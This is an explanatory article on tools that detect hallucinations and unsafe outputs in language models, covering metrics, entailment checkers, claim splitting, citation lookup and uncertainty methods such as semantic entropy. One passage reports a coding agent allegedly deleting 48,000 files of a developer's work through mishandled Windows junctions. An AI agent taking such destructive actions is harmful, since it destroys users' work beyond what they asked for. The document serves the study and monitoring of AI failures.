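# Tools that detect hallucinations and unsafe outputs in AI systems, and the companies that sell them

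## What counts as a failure and what a detector does

A detector, in the widest sense, is any program that takes an AI system's output and returns a score or verdict on whether it has failed. Detectors include hallucination detectors and safety classifiers, and they mostly check large language models. These models have learned from a very large body of text how to continue or answer the text a user gives them, and they write fluently whether or not they have the facts right. They can also produce text that their operator has forbidden, and a model that controls other software can do damage there. Developers use detectors to test a model before release and to monitor it or filter its output afterwards. Companies have sold them since about 2022.

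### Faithfulness and factuality

A hallucination is a statement in an AI output that is false or that its source does not support. Faithfulness, or groundedness, means that the documents given to the model support the output. Factuality means that the output is true. An output can have either property without the other.

*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) includes an example about the first Ebola vaccine. Suppose a model has to answer from a one-sentence news item: "The FDA, the US drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019." Here are three answers it might give.

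| Answer | Faithful to the item? | True of the world? |
|---|---|---|
| "An Ebola vaccine won US approval in 2019." | Yes | Yes |
| "The vaccine's brand name is Ervebo." | No, the item has nothing on this | Yes |
| "The FDA rejected the vaccine." | No, the item contradicts it | No |

Whether a detector should flag the brand name depends on the use. Someone who summarises patients' records would presumably want an added detail like this flagged, true or not, because the record doesn't support it. A newspaper reader might welcome it. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) accepts such additions if they improve the summary and keep it accurate, but acknowledges that researchers had reached no consensus. The table also omits answers that are faithful but false. If the news item had the year wrong, an answer that repeated the wrong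 year would fall into this category, and a check against the item would pass it.

Maynez and colleagues also separated intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent material from the source, from extrinsic ones, which add material the source lacks. They asked annotators to mark both in one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. For each of four systems, 73% to 79% of the summaries contained at least one hallucination. So did 77% of the summaries written by BBC journalists, mostly because journalists add background. The researchers presumed the journalists' additions were true, but over 90% of the systems' additions were wrong. For the systems of 2020, absence from the source was therefore a fair proxy for falsehood. It is probably a worse proxy now, since even in that experiment, the system that was first trained on a large general body of text made more true additions than the others.

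Whether a sentence is a hallucination therefore depends on what it is checked against. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) defines hallucination as a property of an output together with its input and the available evidence. Relative to that evidence, a statement is supported, contradicted or undetermined. Faithfulness comes up most often in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a system fetches documents and the model answers from them. Long answers usually mix good and bad statements, so many detectors first split them into claims, which are single statements that can be checked separately.

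### Harmful content and wrong actions

An answer that is faithful and true, such as accurate instructions for making a bomb, can still be a failure. The standard for these failures is a policy, a written account of what a product may and may not output. The usual tool for detecting them is a safety classifier, a model trained to label text as allowed or harmful under such a policy. Reasonable people read policies differently, so the correct label is uncertain, unlike the date of a vaccine approval.

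AI agents add different failures. An agent is a model that can use tools to run commands, edit files or send messages, and what it does matters more than what it writes. According to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, from September 2026, the coding agent Claude Code allegedly wiped out a developer's work. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the loss to junctions, which are folder entries that lead to a different folder, so a careless deletion in one place can empty another. An agent's closing message may be polite and well written even after an accident like this, so to find the fault a detector needs the trace, which records the agent's steps, including its messages, tool calls and results. Early steps deserve as much attention as late ones because, as Belikova and Rykov point out, an agent can store an unfaithful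 statement in memory or pass it to other tools and agents, which then build on it.

### The common form of a detector

Nearly all detectors have the same basic structure, whatever failure they look for. In Belikova and Rykov's notation, a detector *d* takes an input *x* (the user's question or instruction), an output *y* and some evidence *E*, and computes *d(x, y, E)*. The evidence may be a document, a set of search results, a policy or a trace. Some detectors use no outside evidence and look for signs of uncertainty in the model that produced the answer.

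A detector usually returns a score, and a threshold set by the operator turns it into a verdict. For the third answer about the vaccine, the input is a question about what happened in 2019, the output is "The FDA rejected the vaccine", and the evidence is the news item. A detector might return 0.97 on a scale where 1 means certain failure. With a threshold of 0.5 the verdict is "failure", but with a threshold of 0.99 the same answer would pass. The verdict can apply to the whole answer, to one claim or to a marked stretch of words.

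The program that computes the score may be a small classifier or a full language model. An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's output. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. Probes are white-box methods because they need access to a model's internals, while black-box methods use only text. Companies that build on another firm's model rarely have access to its internals. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, writes that in practice they have the question, the answer and often a source document.

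A detector that sees only the question and the answer can have very little to go on. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might answer "Sydney" or "Canberra". Both are Australian cities and fit the question equally well, but only Canberra is correct. Marín argues that methods which compare only the positions of the question and answer in a numerical map of meanings cannot tell the two apart, because such maps place texts by how people use words, regardless of truth. Marín offers this as a working hypothesis, without a general proof, but it is easy to accept the practical lesson that a detector must get the fact from something other than the wording of the answer.

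### Counting a detector's mistakes

Suppose a product gives 1,000 answers, 50 of which are failures, and a detector checks every answer. These figures are invented.

| | Detector flags it | Detector passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Good output | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all outputs that are failures, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. Recall is the share of failures that the detector flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of good outputs that it flags, here 95 of 950, or 10%. Precision is the share of flags that are real failures, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, here 895 of 1,000, or 89.5%. A program that never flagged anything would have a higher accuracy, 95%.

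Precision surprises people because it depends on the base rate as well as on the detector. With base rate *b*, recall *R* and false positive rate *F*,

precision = *bR* / (*bR* + (1 − *b*)*F*).

Real base rates vary a great deal. For *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) had crowd workers label comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The study found personal attacks in 0.9% of randomly chosen comments and in 16.9% of comments that users wrote around the time Wikipedia blocked them for personal attacks. With the same recall and false positive rate, the invented detector would have a precision of about 7% on the random comments and about 62% on the blocked users' comments.

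Lowering the threshold catches more failures but also flags more good outputs. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a detector scores a random failure above a random good output. For example, if two failures score 0.9 and 0.4, and three good outputs score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the failure has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Because each pair contains one failure and one good output, the AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, and a detector with an excellent AUROC can still raise far more false alarms than correct ones when failures are rare.

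### Where a detector runs

Before release, developers run a new version of a product on a fixed set of test inputs and use a detector to count the failures. The detector's speed hardly matters, and it can give a fair number of wrong verdicts as long as they do not favour one version over another.

After release, the same detector can monitor the system. It scores all or a sample of the logged outputs after users have received them, and staff investigate the ones it flags. Monitoring shows whether failures are becoming more common, but it can't stop a bad answer from reaching a user.

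A guardrail is a detector that runs while the product is in use and can block or change an output. It has to finish before the user gets tired of waiting, and each of its mistakes affects someone. With the counts in the table above, a guardrail would hold back 95 good answers to stop 40 bad ones. Used as a monitor, the same detector would give a reviewer 135 answers to read, 40 of them bad, which many teams would consider worthwhile. OpenAI (2022) launched its chatbot ChatGPT with a guardrail that warned about or blocked some types of unsafe content, and told users to expect both false negatives and false positives.

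### Origins

Filters for harmful content grew out of the moderation of online comments. Wulczyn and colleagues, who worked at the Wikimedia Foundation and Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, collected ten judgements on each of 115,737 Wikipedia comments and used them to train simple classifiers. The best classifier reached an AUROC of 0.966 and did as well as the pooled judgement of three crowd workers. The team could then run it over 63 million comments, far more than people could have read. Classifiers worked better with short runs of characters than with whole words, probably because people misspell insults.

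This collaboration produced Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw launched in 2017. It gave a piece of text a "toxicity" score between 0 and 1. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that publishers such as the New York Times built it into their comment systems, and that at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Researchers then applied it to language models. Of the 241 papers that Hartmann and colleagues surveyed, 29 used it to remove toxic text from training data and 61 used it to evaluate models.

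It was not ideal for either job. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is both rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive people out of a discussion, but the instructions let annotators label a comment toxic if it met either condition. The scores were based on an even split of toxic and harmless text, unlike any real comment section, and most researchers chose their thresholds ad hoc. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the end date for the service and cites advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind.

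Checks for hallucination began with machine-written summaries. The standard way to score a summary was to measure how much its wording overlapped with a human-written one, which is a poor guide to accuracy. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a news report about Nyia Parler, the mother of a quadriplegic man. A summariser called her "Quadriplegic man Nyia Parler", using words that were nearly all in the article. Earlier studies had found such inconsistencies in up to 30% of summaries.

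Labelled examples were scarce, so Kryściński and colleagues made their own from sentences in news articles. They created inconsistent examples by swapping a name, number or pronoun, or inserting a "not", and consistent ones by translating a sentence into another language and back to paraphrase it. They then trained a model, FactCC, on these examples to compare each summary sentence with the entire article. On 503 hand-labelled sentences from real summarisers, FactCC reached 74% accuracy, with both classes weighted equally. The same base model reached about 52%, little better than chance, when trained on existing datasets for logical inference or fact-checking.

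Maynez and colleagues nonetheless found inference somewhat useful. They scored each summary by entailment, i.e. how far it follows logically from the article. These scores had a correlation of 0.43 with human judgements of faithfulness, compared with less than 0.2 for word overlap. The researchers also noted that a summariser could get full marks for entailment by copying the article's first sentence.

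Until late 2022 this was a specialists' problem. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. According to a column in Communications of the ACM, more than a million people tried it within days, and it made the same kinds of mistakes as its predecessors. OpenAI had warned in its launch post of "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers" and gave reasons why these were hard to fix, including that the training process had no source of truth and that a model trained to be more cautious declined questions it could have answered correctly.

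The best-known accidents involve lawyers. In 2023 a Manhattan judge penalised two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for a brief full of court cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has since built a database of court decisions that deal with such material. It held 2,334 cases in late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The quarterly count has begun to fall, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools for the decline, and does not regard the total as especially large.

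Invented cases are easy to detect, however, because a search of court records exposes them at once. Hicks (2026) explains this in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, written on behalf of the Free Law Project, a non-profit that runs a free search of this kind. If a brief cites a real case for a point that the case does not support, the search finds the case but does not flag the error, so somebody still has to read the opinion.

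## Checking an answer against documents or search results

After a search finds the court case a brief cites, someone still has to read the case to check that it supports what the brief says. Software can do part of this reading by estimating whether a given passage supports a given sentence. Nearly every detector that works from evidence repeats this operation, and the designs differ mainly in where the passage comes from and how much of the answer they check at a time.

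### Entailment models

In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. To detect hallucinations, a developer supplies the source document as the premise and a sentence from the answer as the hypothesis. Most detectors merge "contradicts" and "leaves open" into one verdict, "unsupported", but someone correcting the answer may want to know which applies. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs for Scientific Claim Verification* (2026) kept all three verdicts. Small open models received a claim with five retrieved evidence sentences and had to answer "Support", "Contradict" or "Not Enough Evidence", with instructions to watch for numbers, units and qualifiers such as "approximately".

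Vectara, a company that sells RAG software, launched an entailment-based detector called HHEM (Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model) in late 2023. Vectara built it by training DeBERTa, a small language model from Microsoft, first on general inference data and then on pairs of texts labelled for factual consistency. HHEM takes the source and the sentence together and outputs a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means full support and anything below 0.5 counts as a likely hallucination.

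Vectara's own examples show how HHEM scores claims against a source. If the source is "A person on a horse jumps over a broken down airplane", the claim that a person is outdoors on a horse scores 0.996, and the claim that a person is ordering an omelette at a diner scores 0.0005. If the source is that a man "walks into a bar and buys a drink", the claim "A bloke swigs alcohol at a pub" scores only 0.61, which seems fair because the drink may not have been alcoholic. Word order also affects the score. If the source is "Mark Wahlberg was a fan of Manny", the claim "Manny was a fan of Mark Wahlberg" scores near zero, although both sentences contain the same words.

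The first HHEM accepted at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) for the source and summary combined, and it missed additions that read smoothly. In an example from Vectara's *HHEM 2.1*, the source describes the plot of the film *Boyhood*, and the summary adds the names of a director and two writers. The first version scored the summary 0.98, while version 2.1 scored it 0.26. Version 2.1 took 0.6 seconds on a consumer graphics card to check a text of 4,096 tokens. RAGAS, a checker that splits an answer into statements and has a large model judge them, could take 35 seconds with GPT-4. Vectara also uses HHEM to rank language models.

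Even a single sentence can be hard to check, because it may contain several facts and the evidence for each may be spread across several places. *MiniCheck* (2024) gives an example from an interview about airlines. One speaker reports that airlines blame both weather and labour problems on forces outside their control. Another accepts this explanation for weather but not for labour. A machine-written summary reported the airlines' view and added "but experts disagree". That sentence contains four facts, and the interview does not support one of them, that experts disagree with the airlines about weather.

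Existing training data had few cases of this kind, so MiniCheck created its own. GPT-3.5 split a human-written claim into facts, and GPT-4 wrote two sentences for each fact that support it only when combined. GPT-4 then wrote a document that includes all the sentences and supports the claim, plus other versions that each leave one sentence out. If the remaining text no longer supported the fact, that version served as an example of a document that doesn't support the claim. A second batch started from real documents and removed their sentences one at a time. MiniCheck used 14,000 of these examples and 21,000 from an existing inference dataset to train a model with 770 million parameters (adjustable numbers), which is very small by current standards.

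On ten datasets of human-labelled claims, MiniCheck had a balanced accuracy of 74.7%, against 75.3% for GPT-4. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on supported claims and on unsupported ones, so guessing gives 50%. The whole test cost $0.24 to run with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4. Both models did much worse on ExpertQA, a dataset built from questions that experts wrote, where MiniCheck scored 59.0% and GPT-4 59.2%.

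### Lynx and HaluBench

The start-up Patronus AI used much larger models for its detector Lynx, released in July 2024. Lynx is a general language model retrained to judge answers. Patronus built it from the 70-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3 (Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues, *Lynx*, 2024). The team assembled 2,400 training examples, 600 from each of four question-answering datasets, and altered half of the answers to make them wrong. GPT-4o wrote an explanation for each example's label, and Lynx learned to produce an explanation followed by PASS or FAIL.

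Lynx receives a question, a document and an answer. Its prompt requires that the answer not contradict the document or add information beyond it. Lynx does not check whether the system fetched the right document, so a wrong answer that agrees with an irrelevant document passes by the researchers' definition.

To test Lynx, the team built HaluBench, a benchmark of about 15,000 answers from six sources. Four of these sources, which cover finance, medicine and general reading comprehension, had only correct answers. The team asked GPT-4o to change some of them subtly, so that they would still look valid but contradict the evidence. One item uses a report on an American football game in which the Chiefs kicked a 42-yard field goal and the Rams a 41-yard one. The question is which team kicked the longest field goal, and the altered answer is "Rams". Expert annotators checked 200 items from these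 four sources and agreed with the labels 94% of the time.

The fifth source, HaluEval, also contains hallucinations that a model was asked to produce. Only the sixth, RAGTruth, contains mistakes that models made without being asked to while answering from documents. The table gives accuracy on the whole benchmark and on RAGTruth alone.

| Model | HaluBench, average of six parts | RAGTruth part |
|---|---|---|
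| Lynx, 70 billion parameters | 87.4% | 80.2% |
| GPT-4o | 86.5% | 84.3% |
| Lynx, 8 billion parameters | 82.9% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters, before retraining | 80.1% | 83.8% |

Ravi and colleagues concluded that Lynx outperformed GPT-4o, and its average score was 0.9 points higher. On RAGTruth, however, the retraining made Llama 3 worse. Only 160 of the 900 RAGTruth answers contain hallucinations, so a program that never flagged anything would score 82.2%, more than Lynx. GPT-4o had altered answers in the same way for the training set and the test, and it seems likely that Lynx had partly learned to recognise these alterations. When the team added 2,000 RAGTruth examples to the training data, accuracy on RAGTruth rose to 85.8%. *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (2025), an independent comparison, left out Lynx's results on four datasets because Lynx had been trained on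 them.

In later tests reported in Patronus AI's *Lynx 2.0 Guide*, a new version with 8 billion parameters scored 82.6%, about the same as the original 70-billion-parameter model's 82.2%. The team behind a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar ran the large Lynx model on 2,989 answers. According to *MAM-AI* (2026), it caught almost every hallucination, but its precision (the share of flagged answers that were hallucinations) was only 0.36 to 0.57, because it also flagged refusals and incomplete answers. The team had GPT-5 recheck each flagged answer and counted only contradictions and unsupported additions. Patronus AI's *Lynx* documentation now lists the product as retired, though the research remains public.

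Of the open detectors published since, FaithLens has some of the strongest reported results. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 8 billion parameters, trained to give useful explanations for its verdicts. A larger model wrote the training explanations, and the team discarded any that came with a wrong verdict or failed to make a smaller model more confident of the right label. Reinforcement learning then rewarded FaithLens for correct verdicts and for explanations that led a Llama model not trained for the task to the correct verdict. Averaged over 12 tasks, FaithLens scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and o3, though the comparison predates the leading models of late 2026. An explanation that helps a weaker model reach the right verdict may not describe how FaithLens reached it, but it gives readers a place to start checking.

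### Marking the unsupported words

A FAIL on a long answer doesn't show where the fault is, so some detectors score every word. *LettuceDetect* (2025) trained a small language model called ModernBERT on RAGTruth, whose annotators had marked hallucinations word by word. The detector takes the source, the question and the answer as one text of up to 4,096 tokens and gives each token of the answer a probability of being hallucinated. It then joins neighbouring tokens above 0.5 into a span. On the *Boyhood* summary, a detector of this kind should mark the director and the writers but not the plot. LettuceDetect has since gained support for seven languages, and *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) used its method to train detectors for Danish and Icelandic.

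*CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) detects unsupported words by measuring how strongly the retrieved documents influenced each token as the model wrote it. The documents should have less influence on invented words than on grounded ones. Once a fact from the documents has entered the answer, however, later words can draw on the answer instead, so CORTEX also traces influence through the earlier tokens to avoid false alarms. It improved detection for three language models on two benchmarks, but it is a white-box method, so it suits only teams that run the model themselves.

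### Grounding checks in the cloud

Amazon, Microsoft and Google have all offered grounding checks as cloud services, so customers don't have to run a detector themselves. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes the one in Amazon Bedrock, a service for building on language models. A request contains a source of up to 100,000 characters, a user's query of up to 1,000 and a response of up to 5,000. The check scores the response separately for grounding in the source and relevance to the query. The customer sets a minimum for each score, between 0 and 0.99, and chooses whether Bedrock blocks a response that scores below a minimum or only reports it.

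Suppose the source gives the capitals of the UK and Japan, and the user asks for the capital of Japan. "The capital of Japan is London" gets a low grounding score. "The capital of UK is London" is true and grounded but gets a low relevance score because it doesn't answer the question. In a more realistic banking example, the source lists a 23.99% charge for late credit card payments, and the response gives 23.99% as the card's transaction charge. AWS classes this response as ungrounded, even though the number is in the source.

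The check has two tiers. The default, Classic, lowers the grounding score for anything the source does not state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrases. AWS does not support it for chatbots. The Standard tier is for conversation and reasoning. Because the tiers can score the same response differently, AWS advises customers who switch to retest their thresholds on their own data. With streaming, users see the response as the model writes it. The relevance check passes the whole response if any chunk is relevant, so Bedrock can mark a streamed response as irrelevant only after the user has received all of it.

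### Splitting an answer into claims

Someone who asks a chatbot for a biography usually supplies no document, so the checker must find the evidence. The usual procedure is to split the answer into claims, look up each one and count the share that the evidence supports. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, defined the best-known score of this kind. For an answer *y*,

score(*y*) = number of atomic facts in *y* that the source supports / number of atomic facts in *y*,

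where an atomic fact is a short statement with one piece of information. A model's FActScore is the average over all the prompts it does not decline to answer. The definition assumes that support is never debatable, that every fact matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they fit these assumptions reasonably well.

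For the paper FActScore, human checkers assessed biographies that three systems of the time had written of 183 people. The share of facts that were supported was 42.5% for OpenAI's InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for the search engine Perplexity. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as its subjects became rarer, and all three systems made more errors towards the end of a biography. Scoring whole sentences would have been too coarse, since 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Manual checking cost about $4 per biography, so the team automated both splitting the text into facts and checking them. The automatic scores came within two percentage points of the human ones.

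SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) checks claims against Google Search instead of Wikipedia, so it can cover more topics. Like FActScore, it tries to verify every claim in an answer, which makes little sense for advice or opinion. VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracts only claims that evidence could plausibly prove or disprove. According to *VeriFastScore* (2025), such a claim describes a single event or state, with the details of place and time needed to identify it.

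Take this invented four-sentence biography:

*Marie Curie was a physicist and chemist, born in Warsaw in 1867. She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel. In 1911 she won a second Nobel Prize, in Medicine. No scientist of her time was more inspiring.*

Before searching, the splitter replaces "she" with "Marie Curie", because a search engine cannot know whom a pronoun refers to. The smallest reasonable claims, checked against an encyclopedia, are:

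| Sentence | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marie Curie was a physicist. | Supported |
| 1 | Marie Curie was a chemist. | Supported |
| 1 | Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. | Supported |
| 1 | Marie Curie was born in 1867. | Supported |
| 2 | Marie Curie won the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics. | Supported |
| 2 | She shared it with Pierre Curie. | Supported |
| 2 | She shared it with Henri Becquerel. | Supported |
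| 3 | Marie Curie won a second Nobel Prize. | Supported |
| 3 | She won the second prize in 1911. | Supported |
| 3 | The second prize was in Medicine. | Not supported; it was in Chemistry |
| 4 | No scientist of her time was more inspiring. | Not supported; this is an opinion |

The evidence supports 9 of the 11 claims, so the score is 82%. Other ways of cutting the same text give other scores:

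| How the splitter cuts the text | Claims | Supported | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest facts | 11 | 9 | 82% |
| Smallest facts, opinion left out | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| One claim per event or state, opinion left out | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Whole sentences | 4 | 2 | 50% |

Splitting the text into smaller claims raises the score of the third sentence, which earns two points for the true details around its error. Scores from tools that split text differently are therefore not comparable, and a percentage means little unless its publisher says how the text was split. A verdict on the whole answer depends less on the splitting. *HalluLens* (2025) describes a benchmark that reports both the share of false statements and the share of answers that contain at least one. The biography would count among those answers however it was split.

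All the percentages above are also easy to raise by writing less. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867" would score 100%. VeriScore counters this with a term for coverage. If *S* claims are supported and a good answer in that field should contain *K*, coverage is *R* = min(*S*/*K*, 1), and the final score combines it with the supported share *P*:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

With *K* = 6 and one claim per event or state, the four-sentence biography has *P* = 0.75 and *R* = 0.5, so its F1 is 0.60. The single sentence has *P* = 1 and *R* = 1/6, so its F1 is 0.29. According to *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which ran VeriScore with GPT-5, *K* is the median number of supported claims in all the models' answers in a field, so a model's score depends partly on which other models are included. When *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) compared models in English, Spanish and Portuguese, the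 ranking by supported share differed from the ranking by F1 in every language.

Splitting an answer into facts multiplies the number of checks. The biographies in Min and colleagues' study contain 26 to 41 facts each, so comparing each fact with five passages takes 130 to 205 checks per biography. Splitting may not make the verdicts more accurate. *MiniCheck* reports that splitting sentences into facts before checking them raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy by 0.3 points and lowered that of the paper's own best model by 1.4, while time and cost grew two to four times. According to the paper, splitting is still useful for finding evidence and for locating the error within a sentence. When a document is already at hand, it makes sense to check whole sentences first and split only those that fail.

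### Checking that a cited work exists

Invented references are a special case because the only claim to check is that the work exists. A checker can extract the title, authors and year from a reference and look for a matching record in a catalogue. In January 2026, GPTZero, a company best known for detecting AI-written text, reported more than 100 hallucinated citations in papers that had passed expert review and been accepted at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (Lichtenberg, 2026, *We don't want to be a policeman of the Internet*).

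The lookup is essential. *HALLMARK* (2026) asked language models to judge references from memory. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 87% of the invented ones but also flagged 44% of the real ones. Four open Qwen3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, called nearly every reference invented, with a median stated confidence of 0.95, and the larger models did no better. No catalogue contains every thesis, report and book, however, so a reference that a search doesn't find may still be real and needs further checking.

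### Missing, wrong and scattered evidence

For any claim, "not supported" may mean only that the checker found nothing. Min and colleagues examined 30 of Perplexity's statements that annotators had marked as unsupported. In 7 cases, the annotators had read a whole Wikipedia page and typically found no mention of something that should have been there if true. In 3 cases, the annotators had made a mistake, usually because the information was on another page, and in one case Wikipedia was inconsistent. Where a checker searches therefore affects its verdicts. *FactAlign* (2024) ran SAFE with Wikipedia in place of Google. The number of supported claims in each answer had a correlation of 0.93 with the number from the original SAFE, but the correlation for unsupported claims was 0.82.

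Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes an experiment in which giving models summaries of articles by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact along with each claim raised their accuracy by 233% on average. The gain is probably an upper limit, because a fact-checker's article may already contain the verdict. No such article exists for a new claim, so the checker depends on whatever a search returns.

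Even when all the evidence is available, it may be spread across several documents. MiniCheck compares a sentence with each document separately and accepts it if any one of them supports it. Suppose one document gives a company's revenue, another gives its number of employees, and the answer correctly states the revenue per employee. MiniCheck would presumably flag the statement, because neither document alone supports it. The MiniCheck paper suggests joining the documents into one text, but adds that its benchmark doesn't test for evidence spread so widely.

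Joining documents makes the text longer, which causes other problems. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) argues that a model that checks a claim against dozens of sentences at once can miss a subtle contradiction, while a model that looks only at nearby passages can miss evidence elsewhere. It proposes checking at several levels. Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* compares the company's free model, HHEM-2.1-Open, with the newer one it sells, HHEM-2.3. On summaries of media interviews, the free model's recall fell from 0.53 for shorter sources to 0.33 for sources of more than about 4,600 characters, while the commercial model's balanced accuracy stayed at 78%. On summaries of meetings, however, both models did better with longer sources, so length can't be the only cause.

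A detector's maximum input is a poor guide to how much it can check reliably. Patronus AI's *Lynx v2.0 is an 8B State-of-the-Art RAG hallucination detection model* lists a limit of 128,000 tokens, as much as a long book, for the smaller Lynx. Few tests measure how well any detector works at such lengths. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* found that RAG benchmarks with long documents are "severely lacking", partly because long documents are hard for people to annotate.

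The research reports that AI agents now compile from many web sources involve both scattered evidence and long texts. *DeepFact* (2026) introduced a claim checker for these reports that was 83.4% accurate on the team's own benchmark, compared with 58.5% for the best traditional fact-checker. The experts who labelled the claims also made errors at first, but their accuracy rose to 90.9% after three further rounds of review.

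## Detecting errors from the model's own uncertainty

When no document is available to check an answer against, a detector can look for signs that the model was unsure of it. A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness controlled by a setting called temperature. If the model has learned a fact well, most of the probability goes to one answer. Otherwise, several answers have similar probabilities, and the user sees one of them by chance.

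Researchers have found several ways to measure this uncertainty.

| Method | Access needed | Extra model calls per answer | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again and compare the answers | Text only | Usually 5 to 20 more answers, plus the comparisons | Those the model repeats every time |
| Ask the model how sure it is | Text, sometimes token probabilities | One or more | Those the model still accepts when asked |
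| Read the probability of each token | Token probabilities | None | Those written with high probability |
| Train a probe on the activations | The model's internals | None | Those unlike the training examples |
| Have a small open model read the text | Text, sometimes a source document | One pass through the small model | Those that neither the small model's knowledge nor the document exposes |

### Asking the same question again

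*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) proposed a detector that asks a model the same question many times and looks for contradictions. A model will almost always complete "Lionel Messi is a" with "footballer", but many professions are about equally likely after "John Smith is a", so repeated answers will disagree.

To test the idea, the team had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand. About 73% of the sentences contained an error. For each passage, the team drew 20 more from GPT-3 and tried five ways of comparing them with the original. The most accurate was to ask ChatGPT, once for each sample, whether the sample supported a given sentence. The sentence's score is the share of samples that do not support it, so a sentence supported by 5 of 20 samples scores 0.75. Another method, which needed less computation, used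 an entailment model to look for contradictions. Of the other three, one compared wording, one checked whether multiple-choice questions about the sentence got the same answers from the samples, and one counted how often the sentence's words appeared in the samples.

The team measured success by the area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. Random guessing would score 73%, the share of faulty sentences. Asking ChatGPT scored 93.4%, the entailment model 92.5% and the word count 85.6%. GPT-3's own token probabilities scored 83.2% when averaged over a sentence, and 87.5% when the team used only the least likely token in the sentence.

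The ChatGPT variant checked each sentence against 20 sample passages, so an average passage of eight sentences needed 160 checks. Because of this workload, Manakul and colleagues suggested that the entailment model might be the most practical choice. Using 4 samples instead of 20 lowered the correlation with human ratings of whole passages only from 0.78 to 0.76. It is better to use evidence where it exists, since replacing the samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article raised the correlation to 0.86.

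### Semantic entropy

SelfCheckGPT scores the sentences of a particular answer. Semantic entropy scores the question, by measuring how much the model's answers to it vary in meaning. The method must first set aside differences in wording, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer to a question about the capital of France. Software compares each new answer with one member of every existing group and puts the two together if each entails the other in the context of the question. If *p* is the share of answers in a group, the semantic entropy is

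H = −Σ *p* ln *p*,

summed over the groups. Suppose a model answers the question "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times. These results are invented.

| The ten answers | Group sizes | H |
|---|---|---|
| All "Canberra" | 10 | 0 |
| 7 "Canberra", 2 "Sydney", 1 "Melbourne" | 7, 2, 1 | 0.80 |
| All "Sydney" | 10 | 0 |

For the second row,

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80.

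For ten answers, H is highest when all ten differ, at ln 10, or about 2.30. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector would flag the second row, even if the user had received the correct answer. It would pass the third row, in which every answer is wrong, because H depends only on the sizes of the groups and is the same for ten identical answers whether they are right or wrong.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues published the best-known test of the method in Nature, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). They aimed to catch only confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, for example, a model sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. Their definition excludes consistent errors, including misconceptions that a model picks up from its training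 data.

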